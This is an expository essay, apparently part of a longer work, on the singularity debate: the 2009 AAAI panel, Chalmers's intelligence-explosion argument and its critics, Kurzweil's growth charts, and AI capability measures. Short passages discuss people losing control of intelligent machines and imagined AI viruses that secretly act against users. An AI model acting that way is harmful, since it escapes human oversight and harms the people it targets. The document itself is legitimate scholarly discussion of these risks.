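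Readers replied on the magazine's website, and some found weak points in Nordmann's article. His comparison with his grandmother depends on which inventions are counted and how much weight each gets, and he gave no measure for either. One reader compiled a very long list of inventions from the previous fifty years to argue the opposite. The same reader objected, more persuasively, that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity and that the main question is whether anyone can build a self-improving AI. Nordmann's article is strong against Kurzweil's kind of extrapolation but hardly addresses Good's argument.

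### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel to study the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, mention Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity by name. The panel was to consider the "nature and timing" of possible successes in AI, including human-level abilities, and to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

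The panel's 25 members, including its two chairs, were leading researchers, among them Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. None came from the Singularity Institute. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, they met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which is made by splicing genes from one organism into another. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they had chosen the site partly for this association, but they warned against taking the parallel too far. The biologists had faced a sudden new power during a moratorium on their research, whereas AI had progressed gradually, at a pace AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

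One of the panel's three subgroups, chaired by the computer scientist David McAllester, dealt with the pace of AI, public concerns about it and the problem of control. It reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and found "overall skepticism" among the panellists about an explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The panellists still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish kinds of accelerating intelligence, since this would help people judge how likely each kind was.

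Milind Tambe's subgroup dealt with nearer-term problems. It recommended work on privacy, on smoother cooperation between people and machines, and on AI systems that can explain their reasoning and uncertainties. Its members knew of no malicious uses so far, but they could easily imagine viruses that learned about a person over a long period and then secretly acted against them, and they wanted defensive research to begin before such viruses appeared. David Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake in medicine or in choosing military targets, and how people would respond to machines that displayed emotions they did not have.

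Tambe's subgroup is titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing" on AAAI's website but "Shorter-Term Challenges" in the interim report, which contains no dates. The panel therefore left one of the questions in its terms of reference unanswered, at least in public.

McAllester's subgroup also proposed that researchers tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report does not give those reasons. Its remark about disappointing progress comes closest, but that is only some evidence that human-level AI was not near in 2009, and it has little bearing on what would happen once such AI arrived. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the request for a better definition, because it is difficult to know that something is unlikely before knowing what it is. The chairs may have been combining different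 members' views, since only "some" members asked for the definition. A vague claim can also be implausible on every reading, but the panel did not go through the readings. The panel was not unanimous either, since McAllester later said that nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction within a few decades.

The attempt to reassure people began badly. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage that includes a *New York Times* article of 25 July 2009 headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Two days later, *New Scientist* asked in an article what was the worst that could happen.

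Horvitz and Selman reprinted their *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* three years later, in 2012, still noting that the final report had not appeared. This time two commentators replied. Vinge, whose prediction the panel had doubted, wrote a reply milder than his 1993 essay, listing the points he especially agreed with and not arguing about likelihood. He agreed that AI research is a small part of a much larger human effort, with demand for better computing coming from almost everywhere, and that better tools for collaboration between people and machines matter greatly. He thought these tools, together with continued discussion, were the most important way to secure a good outcome. He added that the singularity differs from a problem such as climate change because talk about it is only partly about avoiding disaster, so people would join the effort over time, "mostly for happy reasons".

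The other commentator, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel, was more critical. He thought the report reflected its field's disappointment. After waiting decades for a breakthrough, researchers had come to think of AI as a set of narrow systems, but he believed a breakthrough could still come. He expected inspiration from neuroscience, as in "deep machine learning", which uses layers of processing somewhat as the brain's cortex does. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and to ask how long people would be able to control it and how to keep it from adversaries. Dismissing such scenarios, he warned, might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Arel gave no more argument for a high likelihood than the panel had given for a low one, but AI's later progress did come largely from deep learning, the technique he had named.

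### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers had been interested in the intelligence explosion since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory, and he came across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. The institute said the summits were for academic networking, and in his case they served that purpose. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to work out his views, which he published the next year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

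He wanted to put Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The argument uses three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

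1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Nuclear war, loss of interest and a deliberate ban would all count. He chose this narrow definition because the conclusion would be almost empty if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

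These qualifications make Chalmers's claim much weaker than the singularitarians' forecasts. It would be true even if superintelligence didn't arrive until 2300. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He rejected forecasts based on hardware because he thought finding the right software was the bigger problem.

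Chalmers gave two arguments for premise 1. According to the emulation argument, the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulation of the brain that behaves like a human is AI. According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers considered the standard philosophical objections and found that most of them did not refute this premise. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, but engineers might then build a machine that uses the same processes. John Searle holds that a simulated brain would not really understand anything. Chalmers replied that he could define intelligence by behaviour alone,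 since a machine that acts with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

Premise 2 depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but he pointed out that it is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Brain emulation is not, at least beyond a certain point, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. This is a difficulty because emulation is also his main support for premise 1. He answered that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help people find an extendible method.

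Premise 3 is Good's own step, and Chalmers supplied the mathematics that Good had left out. If the first AI+ exceeds its maker in intelligence by δ, and each machine builds another that exceeds it by at least δ, then the total gain after n generations is at least nδ. This passes any fixed level if n is large enough. Chalmers allowed δ to be a ratio instead, to meet the objection that many small additions need not amount to anything impressive. If every machine were 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold increase.

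The argument works only if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis, considered it the most crucial assumption, and said that an opponent's best hope was to attack it. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or greater intelligence might not bring greater skill at design. Returns might also diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent. The gains would then continue forever but total only about 21 per cent. The thesis needs to hold only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, but the paper does not show that it holds for even a few.

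The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article on the website of IEET, a think-tank for emerging technologies, that he "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparing amounts of intelligence, and Chalmers admitted that there may be no single quantity to compare. He therefore restated the argument without assuming one. The new version needs only an ability G that helps its possessor create systems with more of G, and another ability H that people care about and that rises with G. G might be skill at programming, and H some kind of reasoning. If G explodes, so does H. This version is more careful, but its advocates have to show for each ability that it rises with G. Chalmers thought this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

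### Twenty-six replies

Uziel Awret, who edited the journal's symposium on Chalmers's paper, recalls in his introduction (Awret, 2012) that he and Chalmers planned it at a party after the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. Enough commentaries came in to fill two issues. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist, a neuroscientist and an economist.

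In his response, Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, sorted the 26 articles by attitude:

| Attitude to a singularity | Articles, roughly | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse the claim that one is likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Lean that way or discuss it with sympathy | 11 | Shulman and Bostrom, Goertzel, Blackmore |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholeheartedly sceptical | 7 | Bringsjord, Greenfield, McDermott |

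The remaining article, by Richard Brown, was mainly about consciousness. These figures are weak evidence of what academics in general thought, because Awret had invited some of the contributors and the rest had chosen to write. People who thought the subject silly had no reason to write about it. The figures do show that by 2012 the idea had defenders with university posts and opponents willing to argue against it at length.

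Several critics attacked premise 1. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield and the AI researcher Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence is more than processing information. Greenfield stressed understanding, and Heylighen the brain's dependence on a body and its surroundings. Chalmers replied that engineers could give an AI a body and a culture, or simulate both. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky doubted that anyone could simulate something as complex as a brain. Chalmers pointed to his timescale, allowing a century for individual cells, another for the rest of the brain's structure and a third for its environment, though he admitted that such estimates "are not science".

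Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, offered what he regarded as a disproof. Computer scientists rank machines by the problems they can solve in principle, and an ordinary computer can never produce a machine of a higher class. So, he argued, ordinary AI can never lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that a higher class is not the same as greater intelligence. If people belong to the ordinary class, so do mice, apes and Einstein, so intelligence can improve a great deal within that class.

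Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were both sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, examined an objection to the evolutionary argument. Any being that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve. Humans would therefore observe the same thing whether such planets are common or almost unique, so their existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom thought there were ways round this, such as evidence that intelligence evolved separately in octopuses. Chalmers found the doubts serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation, the one method he had said is not extendible.

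Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, disputed premise 3. He pointed out that a series of improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit, if each is much smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, because every step must be at least δ. He was right logically, but this shifts the disagreement to whether real machines would keep making steps of that size. That is the proportionality thesis again, and McDermott doubted it. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, argued that a machine able to design machines as well as people do was much further off than Chalmers imagined, and that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design.

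Hanson made the most unusual objection, that the conclusion was too weak to be worth asserting. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade, and cultures also accumulate ability, so he thought superintelligence would come in time without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers calculated that this rate would add 90 IQ points in 300 years, which might produce people as clever as AI+ but would not produce a gap in intelligence like the one between a human and a mouse.

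McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also thought that people had more important things to discuss, such as environmental catastrophe for McDermott and dependence on the internet for Dennett. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, which would leave millions of others to think about the environment.

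Chalmers thought he had partly succeeded in making critics say which premise they rejected. By his count, three of the seven wholehearted sceptics dealt with his arguments in detail, while the other four hardly engaged with them. He was judging his own critics, and Awret was more generous. Awret reads Greenfield and Heylighen as denying specific steps of the emulation argument, and Aleksander as attacking premise 3, although Chalmers puts all three among the four who hardly engaged. Later sceptics still had a specific argument to answer. When the philosopher David Thorstad published his critique of the singularity hypothesis in *Philosophical Studies*, he named Chalmers among the philosophers who had defended the hypothesis at length. The Australian National University's research portal lists 427 citations for Chalmers's paper.

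### Essays with rebuttals attached

Eden and his colleagues organised a conference track, "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies", to clarify which claims the critics were attacking. It met at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona in July 2009, the month newspapers reported on the AAAI panel, and again in Munich in October 2010. Researchers from the Singularity Institute, Dartmouth College and elsewhere presented papers and, according to Eden, discussed how to apply formal risk assessment to AI and whether an AI arms race would resemble the Cold War. None of the participants argued that people should ignore the risks of AI. The tracks therefore brought academics and singularitarians together without testing the idea against its strongest opponents, and the organisers concluded that a proper debate on its merits had not yet taken place.

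Amnon Eden and his fellow editors tried to start an academic debate with a book. In 2010 they called for essays from experts with opposing views, and Eden says they invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject. The planned volume was on "The Singularity Hypothesis", but it came out in 2013 with a plural title, *Singularity Hypotheses*. Its four parts cover the intelligence explosion, the risks of superintelligence, human enhancement, and the critics, some of whom treated belief in the singularity as a kind of religious faith. The editors asked known critics of each essay for a short rebuttal and printed it directly after the essay.

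By December 2012 the subject was more respectable than it had been in 2008. That month, *The Singularity Overview and Framework*, published on Philosophical Disquisitions, said that some people still treated the singularity with derision, but pointed to research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to a new centre at Cambridge. The change was greater among philosophers than among AI researchers, whose scientific society had published nothing more on the question since the interim report of 2009.

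Eden considered the rebuttals a crucial contribution. He complained that many people who attacked the singularity were attacking the plot of *The Terminator*, even though nearly all serious authors reject the idea of a robot uprising. The format made that mistake harder, because each critic had to answer a particular essay. It also exposed sceptics to criticism, as when Arel challenged the AAAI panel. But it could not make critics disagree on the important points, and Vinge used his space to list points of agreement. Each essay also defended a different claim, so the critics did not all address the same premises, unlike those in Chalmers's symposium.

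The controversy continued after the book. Eden wrote in 2016 that the debate had "barely begun" and that sensational headlines since 2013 had caricatured it. Some critics still denied that AI had ever made a genuine breakthrough, and said that each new system was only a narrow application of older technology. Eden therefore left open whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent, and thought that answering this might require measuring different systems' intelligence on one scale. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed such a measure in 2007, but it relies on a quantity that is very hard or impossible to calculate, and nobody had yet tested it in practice.

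## Why did critics ask for numbers, and what was wrong with the charts?

Singularitarians had already been publishing numbers for years when Eden wanted a scale of intelligence in 2016. The best-known evidence for a singularity is a set of charts in Kurzweil's books and essays. Critics complained that the charts seemed to measure something nobody had defined. Anyone can count transistors or dollars, but "progress", "change" and "intelligence" had no agreed unit, so nobody could check whether they were growing exponentially or measure how wrong a forecast had been.

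The physicist Theodore Modis made this complaint most persistently. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's 2005 book. Modis recalls in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that ten years earlier he had thought he was the first to discover the subject. He then avoided the singularitarians because he thought they sounded unscientific. The BBC's *Horizon*, which was considering a film on the singularity, found even Modis's work "too speculative". Modis called Kurzweil's book one of the most serious on the subject, but also a kind of "para-science". He wanted singularitarians to start from natural laws, define their terms precisely, verify their data and estimate their uncertainties.

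### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law is an argument as well as a trend. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An evolutionary process uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones, so its rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. As the process becomes more effective, it attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth.
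3. Technology continues biological evolution, so it follows the same pattern.
4. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential. A new method then replaces it, and exponential growth continues.

Step 4 holds only if a replacement turns up every time, and Kurzweil's best support for it comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected the fifth to reach its limits by 2019 and a sixth to take over.

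Instructions per second per dollar is a real unit, and another researcher could repeat the work with a different sample of machines, though the choice of machines matters. Hutter, who agrees with most of the case for a singularity, warns readers about data selection in Kurzweil's plots. He credits the warning to Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who also thinks a singularity is likely.

The law is much harder to check when Kurzweil applies it to progress as a whole. He holds that the rate of "paradigm shift", or fundamental change of method, doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years adds up to about 14,800 such years over a century, and Kurzweil expects the doubling to get faster. In the same essay he expected a century of progress,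 at the then-current rate, within 25 calendar years. Those 25 years have passed, but nobody can tell whether he was right because he gave no way to measure such progress.

### Choosing the milestones

The chart that drew the most criticism is "Countdown to Singularity", from *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). It plots key events from the origin of life to recent technology. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the next event, the appearance of complex cells, while 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration, with technology taking over smoothly from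 biology.

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events. Kurzweil counts the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as steps towards the singularity, but a biologist could find similar branchings in the ancestry of cows. Charted the same way, cows would have progressed as fast as primates for the first few billion years. The choice of technological events is open to the same objection. According to World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009), the chart includes stone tools, printing and personal computers but not aeroplanes, nuclear weapons or spaceflight.

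Kurzweil had prepared an answer by also plotting 15 lists of key events by different compilers, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Together they formed a thicker line with the same trend. Two of the lists were by his critic Modis. Modis had also grouped the events into 28 clusters, or "canonical milestones", and these showed the same progression.

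The 15 lists are good evidence against the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but they do little to rule out a bias shared by all the compilers. People know recent history in more detail than distant history, so anyone who lists the great events of all time will probably name several from the past few centuries and very few from any particular million years before the dinosaurs. If all 15 compilers did this, their lists would produce similar lines when charted.

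The chart also can't show a gap between a milestone and the next event that is longer than the milestone's age, because the next event must have happened before today. Recent milestones therefore have short gaps whether or not history has sped up. The chart could still be informative, because a complete record of evenly spaced events would give a flat line rather than a sloping one. But nobody has a complete record or a rule for deciding which events belong in it.

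### A line that always ends today

In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum, in *The Singularity*, agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, he found that major inventions should have been arriving about once a week.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium. He argued that such a chart will seem to reach its singularity at whatever moment someone draws it. Someone who drew it in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was due that year.

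Suppose a historian picks one great event from each of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each age and each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. If the historian extends the line, the next events fall one year ago, five weeks ago and less than four days ago, and infinitely many more follow before the present. A historian who chose events the same way in 1800 would have drawn an identical line that ended in 1800.

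Kurzweil answered both critics. He told Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a line on such a chart, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" and said that the milestone charts were meant only to show past acceleration. He said that a forecast requires an ordinary time axis, a logarithmic scale for the quantity, and reasons to think that growth will not level off. He offered another chart of this type, showing how long people took to adopt communication technologies from the telephone to the mobile phone.

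Kurzweil is right about the mathematics, but his reply means that the chart, though called a countdown, contains no information about when the singularity will happen. His dates have to come from other charts, mainly those about computing.

### The missing knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technological change was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) replies that exponential curves have no knees. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the vertical scale of the graph.

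A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 in year 10 and about a million in year 20. On a graph that ends at year 10, the curve stays near the bottom until about year 6 and then turns sharply upwards. On a graph that ends at year 20, the first ten years look flat and the bend comes at about year 16. On a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line.

Kurzweil conceded to Kelly that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but said its effects change as it grows. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later, growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes followed the same curve and changed the world.

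This is a reasonable defence of the word "knee", but it means that we cannot date the knee from the shape of the curve. To date it, someone has to know how large the quantity must be before it changes the world. For AI, Kurzweil used the computing power of the brain as the threshold. He estimated it in four ways, got answers between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and used the highest. If computing power doubles every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years, so the forecast looks robust.

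Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts the curve of computing power but objects to its labels, which equate a given speed with the brain of some animal. Defenders usually say that the labels might need to move slightly earlier or later. That helps only if speed is what separates a computer from a brain. If computers also lack the right software, a fast enough machine could arrive on schedule without being intelligent. Kurzweil forecast separately when the software would be ready.

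### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Much of the dispute concerns three curves that look alike at first. In the simplest case, a quantity x starts at 1 and initially grows by about 10 per cent a year.

- In exponential growth, the growth rate stays at 10 per cent.
- In logistic growth, the rate falls as x approaches a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, the rate is 10 per cent × (1 − x/1,000), and the curve is S-shaped. Biologists use it for rabbits in a fenced field, and forecasters use it for the spread of new products.
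- In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with size. Here it is 10 per cent × x, which gives the formula x = 1/(1 − 0.1t) after t years.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.71 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 7.34 | – |
| 40 | 54.6 | 51.8 | – |
| 80 | 2,981 | 749 | – |

After 40 years of data, the exponential and logistic columns differ by about 5 per cent. Few measurements of technological progress are that accurate, so a forecaster in year 40 could not tell whether growth would stop at 1,000 or continue forever. If the ceiling were a million, the gap in year 40 would be less than one part in ten thousand. Anyone who extends the curve by another 40 years has to make an assumption about the ceiling that can't be derived from the data.

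Only the hyperbola meets Hutter's strict definition of a singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the rate of progress in Kurzweil's version rises towards infinity. But his curve is exponential, or doubly exponential, and never reaches it. He told Drum that it "does not reach a mathematical singularity" but eventually reaches fantastic levels. He also told Kelly that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, not to infinity. Growth models in which progress speeds up further progress can produce a hyperbola if the feedback is strong enough.

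The milestone chart looks more like the third curve than the first. At both ends of its line, the gap to the next event is about half the milestone's age. If gaps shrink in proportion to the time left before some date, the rate of events follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity on that date. Here, that date is the day from which the chart-maker counts the ages. If the rate had instead doubled every decade, it would have been a million times slower two hundred years before the personal computer, and the wait between milestones would have been about 15 million years, compared with 14 years at the personal computer. Kurzweil says only that the rate is doubling every decade "right now", so this does not refute him, but the long straight line is not evidence for the doubling either.

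### Where is the ceiling?

Modis (2011) argued in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every exponential describing a real growth process is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve, which eventually levels off. He considered this the most basic objection to the singularity. Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies level off, but thought that new ones would replace them and that the ultimate limits lay so far beyond the singularity that they did not matter. Modis replied that a series of small S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

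Both sides therefore expected a ceiling but disagreed about its height, which Modis tried to calculate. If growth has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds the logistic curve by p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the difference is 15 per cent, which he thought most people would notice. So a process that still looks exponential has reached at most about 13 per cent of its ceiling, and the ceiling is at least seven times the present level.

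This calculation gives only a minimum, which a singularitarian would happily accept. To get a maximum, Modis argued that a process at less than about 10 per cent of its ceiling cannot yet have a serious impact on society. He compared it to a seedling that rabbits can still eat. He checked this threshold against three cases. By the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport, cumulative US oil production had reached about 7 per cent of the ceiling he fitted to it. The figure was 8 per cent for world population and 11 to 13 per cent for transistors on a chip. He concluded that whatever was already changing society in Kurzweil's time could grow by a factor of 14 at most, and that this would not be alarming.

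The maximum is the weak part of Modis's argument, because three cases cannot establish a law and nothing in the logistic equation connects a percentage of the ceiling with an impact on society. All three ceilings were also forecasts, since cumulative oil production, transistor counts and population were still growing when he wrote.

His own forecasts show how hard it is to estimate a ceiling from a curve. He put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72 per cent of the population, expected little growth above 67 per cent in the European Union, and predicted that the rest of the world would rise from 18 to 33 per cent within ten years. He accepted that Africa, China and India would eventually go much higher, but only after they had built the infrastructure. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about two-thirds of the world's people were online in 2023. Even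 if every American and European was online, about 60 per cent of everyone else must have been too.

Modis made a stronger case against Kurzweil's statistics. Kurzweil had fitted an exponential to US gross domestic product and judged the fit by its correlation coefficient, which was close to 1. Modis pointed out that two curves can correlate highly without matching, since any two rising straight lines correlate perfectly even if one is almost flat and the other almost vertical. He instead used a measure of the distance between the curve and the data, which gave 1,112 for a logistic curve and 3,250 for the exponential. Some of that advantage is automatic, because a logistic curve has one more adjustable number and is nearly identical to an exponential when its ceiling is set high enough. A better fit to past data also doesn't show where the ceiling is, as the internet forecast demonstrated.

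### Counting what failed to appear

A fairer test is to make a forecast and check it later. In 2002 Modis used his milestones to predict that the rate of change would soon stop accelerating and begin to fall. He checked this prediction two decades later in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. An exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found none. The logistic trend put the next one at around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

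Modis named dates in advance, so his forecast can be tested in a way that Kurzweil's "years of progress" never could. But the test still depends on someone deciding what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast could nominate the gene-editing method CRISPR or the breakthrough in deep learning, both from 2012, and Modis would have no way to prove the enthusiast wrong. His test therefore relies on an undefined quantity, which is what he had criticized in Kurzweil's work. His original lists were also compiled with hindsight, which nobody has for the past few years.

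The physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to avoid personal judgement by using other people's records. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he divided the number of innovations listed in a standard history of science and technology by the world's population, and found that the rate per person had peaked in 1873. US patents per capita had peaked in 1915. If he was right, innovation had been slowing for about a century while Kurzweil's curves were rising.

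Huebner's result depends on dividing the number of innovations by the population. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the total number of innovations per year could have tripled while the number per person fell. The rate per person is a sensible measure of how productive people are, but a singularity depends on the total. John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating change, also objected that much recent innovation happens inside machines, where historians do not notice it. Patent counts have the advantage of being official, but they change with the law, the fees and the habits of companies. Huebner's data do not show that progress has slowed, but they are a useful warning that a reasonable choice of measure can reverse the trend.

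### Measuring intelligence

Good's argument requires that intelligence can grow, but it does not require a measure of progress. IQ does not provide a scale for this growth, because a score places a person relative to other people. A score of 150 does not mean 50 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100. Chalmers's example of machines that are each 10 per cent more intelligent than their makers assumes a scale on which such percentages are meaningful.

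A scale that only ranks systems cannot show what kind of growth is taking place, so the question of whether intelligence "explodes" has no answer until somebody justifies the unit of measurement. Suppose one examiner scores four successive AI systems 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a test, and a second scores them 2, 4, 8 and 16. Both rank the systems identically, but progress is linear on the first scale and exponential on the second. A third examiner could choose numbers that make it hyperbolic.

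Hutter thinks Chalmers's way of doing without a single quantity is clever but doesn't make clear what a society of such minds would be like.

His own measure, the one he proposed with Legg, does rest on a definition. It gives a system π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the system can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K, the quantity that makes the score so hard to calculate, is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. A system is intelligent, on this definition, if it does well in many different situations.

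Under this definition, no system can score above 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and V is never above 1. Intelligence on this scale therefore cannot grow exponentially for long, let alone become infinite. That doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, because a small rise in the score might correspond to an enormous difference in what a system can do. But the measure cannot show how large that difference would be.

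Researchers now use more practical measures. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months after publication lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

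The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for the OpenAI model of that name. The index can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, but its zero and unit are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale, so it makes no sense to call one model 10 per cent more capable than another.

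These measures partly answer Eden's question. They put different systems on one scale and leave little doubt that AI systems have become more capable at the kinds of task tested. But they don't settle what kind of growth this is. METR's horizon looks exponential, having doubled about eight times in three years, while Epoch's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, which looks like a straight line. Both describe much the same progress, and the difference comes mostly from the choice of unit, as with the two examiners.

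A shrinking doubling time would be a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, and METR's January figures contain one. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A hyperbola would produce this pattern, but so would a single change of pace. Epoch's data fit a single change better. In data up to the end of 2025, its index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and the rate has been fairly steady since.

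The tests also have a ceiling. When a model can do nearly all of METR's tasks, its measured horizon stops being informative, and a chart of the results could level off like a logistic curve even if the models were still improving. Longer tasks would help, though METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. Even then, the results would not show how much of the improvement came from AI systems working on their successors, which Good's argument depends on.

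## What have attempts to measure a runaway feedback loop found?

AI systems can improve quickly without a feedback loop if companies spend more on them each year. To find out whether AI is speeding up its own development, researchers have to compare the effort put into the work with the resulting progress. Economists had long made such comparisons for drugs, crops and computer chips. From about 2008, they and a few singularitarians began to treat Good's "unquestionably" as a question about rates, asking whether each improvement in AI leads to another of the same proportion and whether the next one comes sooner.

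### From growth modes to returns on thinking

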